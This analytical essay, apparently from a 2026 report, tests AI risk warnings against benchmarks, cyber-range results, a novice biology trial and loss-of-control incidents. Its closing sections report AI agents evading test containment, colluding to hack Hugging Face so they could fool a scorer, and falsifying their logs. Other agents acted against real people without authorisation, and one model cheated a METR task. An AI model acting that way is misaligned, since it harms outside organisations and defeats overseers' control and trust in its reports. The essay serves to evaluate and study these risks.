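GPT-6 Astra also continued the trend on Epoch's index, where the best score rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year. Scores on single tests could rise much more sharply. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that a model has to work out without instructions, the best AI system scored 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% six months later. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra reached 99.9% with additional software OpenAI had designed for it. A headline could truthfully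 use either number, so anyone comparing two models on this test has to check that both had the same help.

GPT-6 Astra beat the trend on at least one measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028, based on data up to April 2026.

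The best evidence for a real acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn examining data on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR thinks AI's help with the research caused most of this acceleration, which matters more for the warnings about loss of control than the acceleration itself.

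The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Naam points out that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so part of its rise was catching up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, stresses that the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

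Outsiders can't tell from public models whether AI capability is growing as fast as the warnings say. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that progress in those models can be read as one jump at Mythos, with steady growth before and after it. The argument for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's assessment without seeing that evidence, much as Americans once had to trust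 agencies that kept their evidence about foreign missiles secret.

### Beyond the available tests

People who warn about AI have often said it is too early to test the dangerous systems because nobody has built them. By 2026, some systems were too capable for the available tests.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact. In May METR added a notice to its chart saying that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

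Cheating also made time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
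|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

11,400 hours is almost six years of work at 2,000 hours a year. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Quoting only the 270 hours would inflate the threat, but it would also be misleading to quote only the 11.3 hours, because that would hide most of the uncertainty.

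Other tests became too easy. The best score on the hardest section of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored nearly 98% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the section exhausted. Such a test can no longer distinguish a model that barely passes from one that could do far harder mathematics.

Researchers keep writing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November on which the best model scored 12%. The people who write a test decide how hard it is, so that score doesn't mean AI is weak, just as 98% on FrontierMath doesn't mean it is all-powerful.

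METR also changed its approach. In September METR (2026) judged Claude Opus 5.5 partly on five demanding tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a fixed budget. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update from METR, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised numerical estimates of extinction risk, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

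### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known alarming forecast that gives dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and may then escape human control. In early 2026, the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years away would take about three.

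Commenters on tdo's post had noticed the shortfall earlier. One pointed out that *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. Another noted that the steepest curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, compared with GPT-5's 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would reach that level that year. None did, but Mythos reached about four hours in early 2026, according to Naam, months after the forecast date.

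Forecasters with calmer views made larger mistakes by underestimating progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Even some people who worry about AI underestimated it. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

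The claim that AI would improve faster than most experts expected was correct, but the most dramatic timetable was too fast. *AI 2027* also published its own error and revised its dates. People inflating a threat on purpose would be more likely to keep repeating the old dates.

### Have returns diminished?

In November 2025, sceptics argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that progress was slowing despite soaring costs. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

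Exam scores are a poor measure of how fast AI capability is growing, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. A model that improves from 50% to 66% eliminates about a third of its mistakes, as does one that improves from 88% to 92%, but the first gains 16 points and the second only 4. By 2025 the best models scored near the top of MMLU, so they could make only small gains on it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* also says that progress shows no "inflection point", no moment at which AI begins to accelerate its own development. But the line on its graph comes from a formula that converts growth in computing power into predicted improvement, not from test results, so it would stay smooth however the models performed.

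Later results contradict the claim that progress was stalling. Epoch's index rose at least as fast in the year after GPT-5 as it had before. The claim that progress costs more each year has held up better. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain much of it. Both can be true if the extra money went on staff, data and experiments. Progress could still slow down when investors stop paying the rising cost.

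### Why tests run ahead of real work

Naam's better objection is that tidy tests make AI look far more useful than it is. He calculates, from data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies, that their models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index are 33 to 41 times longer. METR had already said that its tasks might take an expert on the project as little as a tenth of the listed time, but that would explain only part of the gap.

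He also says real ability is growing much more slowly than projected in the charts. OpenAI's data on this are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents were more likely to complete a task of four to eight hours than they had been in March to complete one half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. The slower growth that Naam reports is for an 80% success rate, which matters more to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it. OpenAI produced the March and October estimates itself, and some of the improvement may have come from its researchers learning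 which tasks to give the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Models have improved, but they still fall short on some professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch's own employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of staff, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, was less than a month old. OpenAI released it on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

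The gap is wider still in the economy. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases can grow more slowly than coding because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and the rest on planning, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time.

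Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Such slow results count against forecasts in which a rise in test scores transforms the economy within months, though they don't prove that the technology is weak, since firms took decades to reorganise factories around electric motors.

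### From capability to harm

A slow economic effect is only partly reassuring, because a criminal doesn't need to reorganise a company or satisfy a manager to use AI. A tool that works one time in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times, so a 50% or even a 10% success rate is a more relevant threshold for this risk than 80%.

Capability is only one of the things that determine how much damage people do with AI. In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 100 of them succeed. A better model doubles their success rate from 10% to 20%. That would lead to 200 successful attacks if the developer did nothing, but only 60 if it banned enough accounts to cut the attempts to 300. Defenders may also use the same model to repair their systems first, and a weaker model can do more damage than a stronger one if a company connects it carelessly to the internet.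 Capability scores don't measure these differences, so finding out whether harm is growing requires counting attacks and losses.

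## Do tests bear out the warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons?

Warnings about the misuse of frontier AI mostly concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, and evidence is much easier to get about cyberattacks. Researchers can let an AI system attack a simulated network, and criminals attack real networks every day. Nobody can ethically test whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon, and biological attacks are so rare that a year without one does little to prove the risk is low.

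### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. Anthropic (2026) said the model had abilities that "could reshape cybersecurity". It offered the model to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

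Anthropic claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. These are flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. In a technical account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that Mythos had combined four flaws in a web browser into one working attack. Anthropic also predicted that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that some of those developers might be less careful.

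Outsiders could not easily check the claim about thousands of flaws, because companies have good reason to keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. The number doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use, just as the count of hundreds of thousands of "probes" of American defence computers didn't show how many intruders got in.

Some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. The announcement brought Anthropic attention, but the company also gave up sales to everyone outside the group and promised $100 million of free use.

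Other sceptics tried to match Mythos's findings with smaller, cheaper models. The comparison is fair only if the small model searches as much code as Mythos did. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. A small model correctly flags 9 of the 10, but also flags a tenth of the sound sections. If a tester shows it only the flawed sections, it appears to be 90% accurate. If it has to search the whole program, it raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the 9 real ones, and someone has to check them all. Even so, if cheap models can recognise the flaws when shown the right section, keeping Mythos from attackers protects the public less than Anthropic implied.

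The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, accepted that the newest models could find unknown software flaws but denied that this was a sudden jump. It cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would rise from about 60% to roughly 87% in a year, which turned out to be about right. But a steady rise in programming scores doesn't rule out a jump in hacking, which requires an AI system to carry out many different steps in the right order.

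### What the British government measured

The law firm Stephenson Harwood says governments wanted independent verification of Anthropic's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was well placed to provide it because it had given models the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level exercises. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

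These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps. So AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

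AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also solved a second network in 3 of 10 runs, and the first version had never solved it, so some of the improvement was probably real.

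Anthropic also correctly predicted that others would soon catch up, at least in the case of its main rival. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will reach this level even if they don't aim for it.

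AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

The doubling times are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had timed few people on them. Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. AISI therefore knew that Mythos was above the trend, but not how far above.

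The Last Ones was also much easier to attack than a well-run company network. The models started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was watching for intruders, the network lacked common defensive software, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos was a marked advance, but in April there was no public evidence that it could defeat a competent security team.

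### GPT-6 Astra and the hardened network

Five months later, OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own product. It said in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy, and on 1 September it said that Astra had. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
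- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

The first outside evidence only partly supported the rating. The security company Irregular tested Astra and concluded that criminals using it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which have strong protection throughout. On Irregular's separate exercises in attacking networks, Astra scored 100%, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

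AISI published stronger evidence on 1 December, from tests on a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with a security company and did not deliberately leave any way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received only the objective, and did original research and built their own tools to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for a single quick run.

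Zero Energy fits OpenAI's second condition closely. It was still a simulation, though, and several things made the attack easier than it would normally be:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that are supposed to stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
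- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable for simulations like this one, but the results don't establish a minimum for what the models would do to a real company, where a security team might notice them and cut them off.

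Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more careful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said the tests neither prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor show that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks, and that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British companies on their own. He expected models that anyone can download to reach Astra's level during 2027, since they trail the best models by four to six months.

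### Attacks on real networks

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few. A year later, several Western governments reported attacks within a few weeks of one another.

The best-documented case is the attack on the European Commission, which the Commission detected on 22 October 2026. Its spokesman called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source program that connects language models to hacking software and runs much of an attack by itself. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used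 AI tool*, relays reports that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll and medical reimbursements. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

At the end of November, Canada said attackers who seemed to be using AI had broken into its export permit system. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pensions services offline, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The Canadian system was back within days.

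These governments published little evidence of what the AI had done. An organisation that has let intruders in also has an interest in describing the attack as new and formidable. The evidence about ARTEX, though, comes from several sources. The EU's cybersecurity service warned about it on 5 November. The FBI said a week later that attackers had used it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Microsoft also saw hackers linked to China and North Korea using it.

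It is much harder to measure how much damage AI added. In Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the Canadian government says that many of the techniques and flaws were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. Some of these attacks would probably have happened without AI. Measuring its effect would require comparing the number of successful attacks before and after tools like ARTEX appeared, and accounting for investigators finding more signs of AI because they now look for them.

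Defenders benefit from the same abilities. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

On cyberattacks, the tests largely bear out the warnings. AI systems can break into simulated networks with little human help, and they have improved faster than AISI projected from its own trends. Real attacks support a milder version of the warnings. Attackers use AI and have disrupted governments with it, but the known results are closed websites and late payments, far less than the $10 billion in damage that NotPetya caused in 2017. No attack so far has caused anything like the mass deaths in the old "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings. Amodei forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, but the date he gave has not yet arrived.

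The main remedies would be worth adopting even if the danger were smaller. Haigh told organisations to repair flaws within hours, take unnecessary systems off the internet and keep tested backups, and he admitted that none of this advice was new. The limits on Mythos were also easy to loosen, and Anthropic later let security teams apply for three levels of access to its most capable models.

### A dated forecast about biological weapons

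On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for six months and found that the AI systems of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He said this would make many more people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

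The forecast is more useful than most because it has a date, between July 2025 and July 2026, but it has no probability. If "substantial" meant 20%, Amodei could be right to warn even though the ability never appeared. He was also predicting what AI would make possible, not that an attack would happen. Researchers can test one part of the forecast, whether AI makes untrained people much better at the laboratory work.

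### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest experiment of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had internet access but no AI. The participants worked in a real laboratory without a teacher for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of a process for making a virus. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease.

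Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but even that difference could have been chance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Too few people finished for the raw counts to be very informative, so the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. The table gives the uplift as a ratio of success rates, so 1 means AI made no difference and 2 means it doubled the success rate.

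| What the researchers estimated | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

If 10 of every 100 novices could do a typical task without AI, about 14 could do it with AI, according to the best estimate in the last row. But the interval runs from about 7 to about 26, so the data are consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling the number who succeed. The researchers estimated about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They could probably rule out an enormous effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these novices and these models.

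The experts and superforecasters the team consulted had expected AI to help much more than it did. They predicted that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of people without it. Models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic material, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants seem to have found a video of someone doing the work more useful than written instructions.

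The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the study, and companies might prefer a reassuring answer. But the researchers had registered their main question in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models it tested. It ended in August 2025, about a month into the period Amodei had named, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last part of the trial. Models improved greatly over the following year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and note that people may get better at using AI and that developers may build tools that make it easier to use. But the trial may overstate the risk in one way, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while someone planning an attack would first have to find equipment and materials.

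The British government gave a more alarming summary in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says, without giving success rates, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". The two findings can both be true, since AI could help with particular tasks without getting many novices through a whole sequence. But "out of reach" is a strong phrase for work that some people in the Boston trial managed with search engines and videos.

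### What the developers decided

Two AI developers took precautions against biological risk just before and during the trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but had not established that it did. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

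The Boston trial included Opus 4, and about four in five participants came from science and technical fields. So the trial came close to testing what Anthropic was unsure about, although its tasks covered only part of the work. The results give no sign that Opus 4 would have made a biological attack easy for such people, but they are too imprecise to show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful. A pandemic would do far more harm than safety filters do, so a developer can justify the filters even if an attack is unlikely, though they also block some legitimate biologists.

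Developers decide for themselves when a model has crossed one of these thresholds, and words such as "significantly" leave them a lot of room.

No publicly known biological attack has involved decisive help from AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI as well. Knowledge is only one of the obstacles to carrying one out. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts to do so with biological agents failed.

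Amodei's forecast therefore remains unproven. In the best experiment, the most likely values indicated a small benefit, and the models tested were from the very beginning of his forecast period. No comparable trial has tested novices with the models of 2026. His warning would count as inflated if he had presented the danger as established, but he called it a risk that depended on safeguards. The evidence does not support the claim that AI has already enabled ordinary people to make biological weapons. Some precautions make sense anyway. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker with or without help from AI.

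### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

Someone who says they "cannot rule out" a danger is claiming only that the evidence against it isn't good enough. They would need positive evidence to say that the danger "has been shown." A company that had run no tests could truthfully say "cannot rule out" about almost any danger, so the phrase is informative only when the reader knows how good the test was and how likely the danger seemed beforehand.

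The Boston trial makes the difference concrete. The researchers calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks. They would have missed such an effect 64% of the time. Suppose that someone had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it did nothing. If AI did nothing, the trial would have had about a 95% chance of finding no significant effect. After seeing that result, the person should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%:

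0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The headline "AI no help to bioweapon makers" would be misleading because it implies that the 40% is zero. "AI may double bioweapon risk" would be almost as misleading, because readers would take the doubling for a finding.

Press reports both understated and overstated AISI's findings about Mythos. AISI had written that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said that Mythos "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which presents an untested question as a negative result. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* overstated the result. AISI's report on the test does not use the word "unprecedented" and called the model "a step up". Tom Quinn was more accurate,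 writing that the institute had been unable to determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

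## Do tests and incidents bear out the warnings about loss of control?

The warning that people will lose control of AI combines four claims: AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, they can do so where it matters, people cannot stop them, and the result is a catastrophe. By late 2026 there was good evidence for the first claim, fair evidence for the second and a little for the third, while the fourth still rested on argument.

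"Loss of control" also has a weaker and a stronger meaning. A United Nations scientific panel defined it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A company could lose control in this sense for an afternoon, whereas warnings about extinction refer to losing it permanently. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, he was right in the weaker sense, but listeners could easily have thought he meant the stronger one.

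### What OpenAI's agents did in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards but had controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

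Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent".

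The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to the first reports, the agents were trying to steal the answers. Some of the tasks were impossible because of faults that nobody had noticed, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

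The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, so they had not misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were targeting the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

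These findings are limited because the investigators looked almost entirely at one week, although agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The investigators also relied on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to read most of the material. Words such as "believed" also need care. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that human terms bring in assumptions about sentience. An agent's written reasoning can show what it was working towards without showing that it felt anything.

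Nothing in the report suggests that the agents hated anyone or sought power for its own sake, as AIs in films often do. But the report doesn't rule out the danger that most researchers fear, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal and treats people's rules as obstacles.

### The other disclosures

Other developers then searched their own records and found similar cases. The table draws on Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* and AISI's *Incident Report*.

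| Who disclosed it | What happened | How the model had internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models got into outside organisations' systems in four incidents | Mistakes in setting up the tests |
| Meta | A model broke into another company's systems and changed them | A mistake by an outside testing firm |
| Google | A model accessed real systems without permission | A mistake in setting up the test |
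| AISI | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | AISI allowed it on purpose |

AISI's case is the best documented. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

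Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate escapes. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it couldn't determine whether they knew the people were real. A faulty prompt in some runs also suggested that there was no legitimate solution, but this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

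Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* relays an Axios report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total includes failed attempts, and Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* notes that some incidents were deliberate tests of whether a model would break its rules. The total therefore doesn't show how many incidents did any damage.

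OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency. The agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. It said it had found nothing else that matched the attack on Hugging Face, where agents had run code on 41 servers. Hugging Face said it had lost some credentials and a limited set of internal data, and had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. These intrusions had real victims, but criminals had already done far more damage with ordinary malware.

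### Faulty tests or faulty systems?

Many security experts blame the people who ran the tests. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the system did not go rogue, because it did what someone asked it to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it. Stephen Casper, who argued for laws that produce better evidence, thought OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored the test well.

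The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, arguing that such a test requires getting around restrictions and hacking servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cites a Financial Times report that the company had received warnings about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". But he wrote before the investigators published their findings, and he described a single program carrying out one odd plan to get the answers. His conclusion that nothing surprising had happened is out of date, because hundreds of agents organised themselves against the scorer, which was not part of any test.

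The evidence supports his complaint about OpenAI much better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the attack entirely. She adds that talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI avoid the blame.

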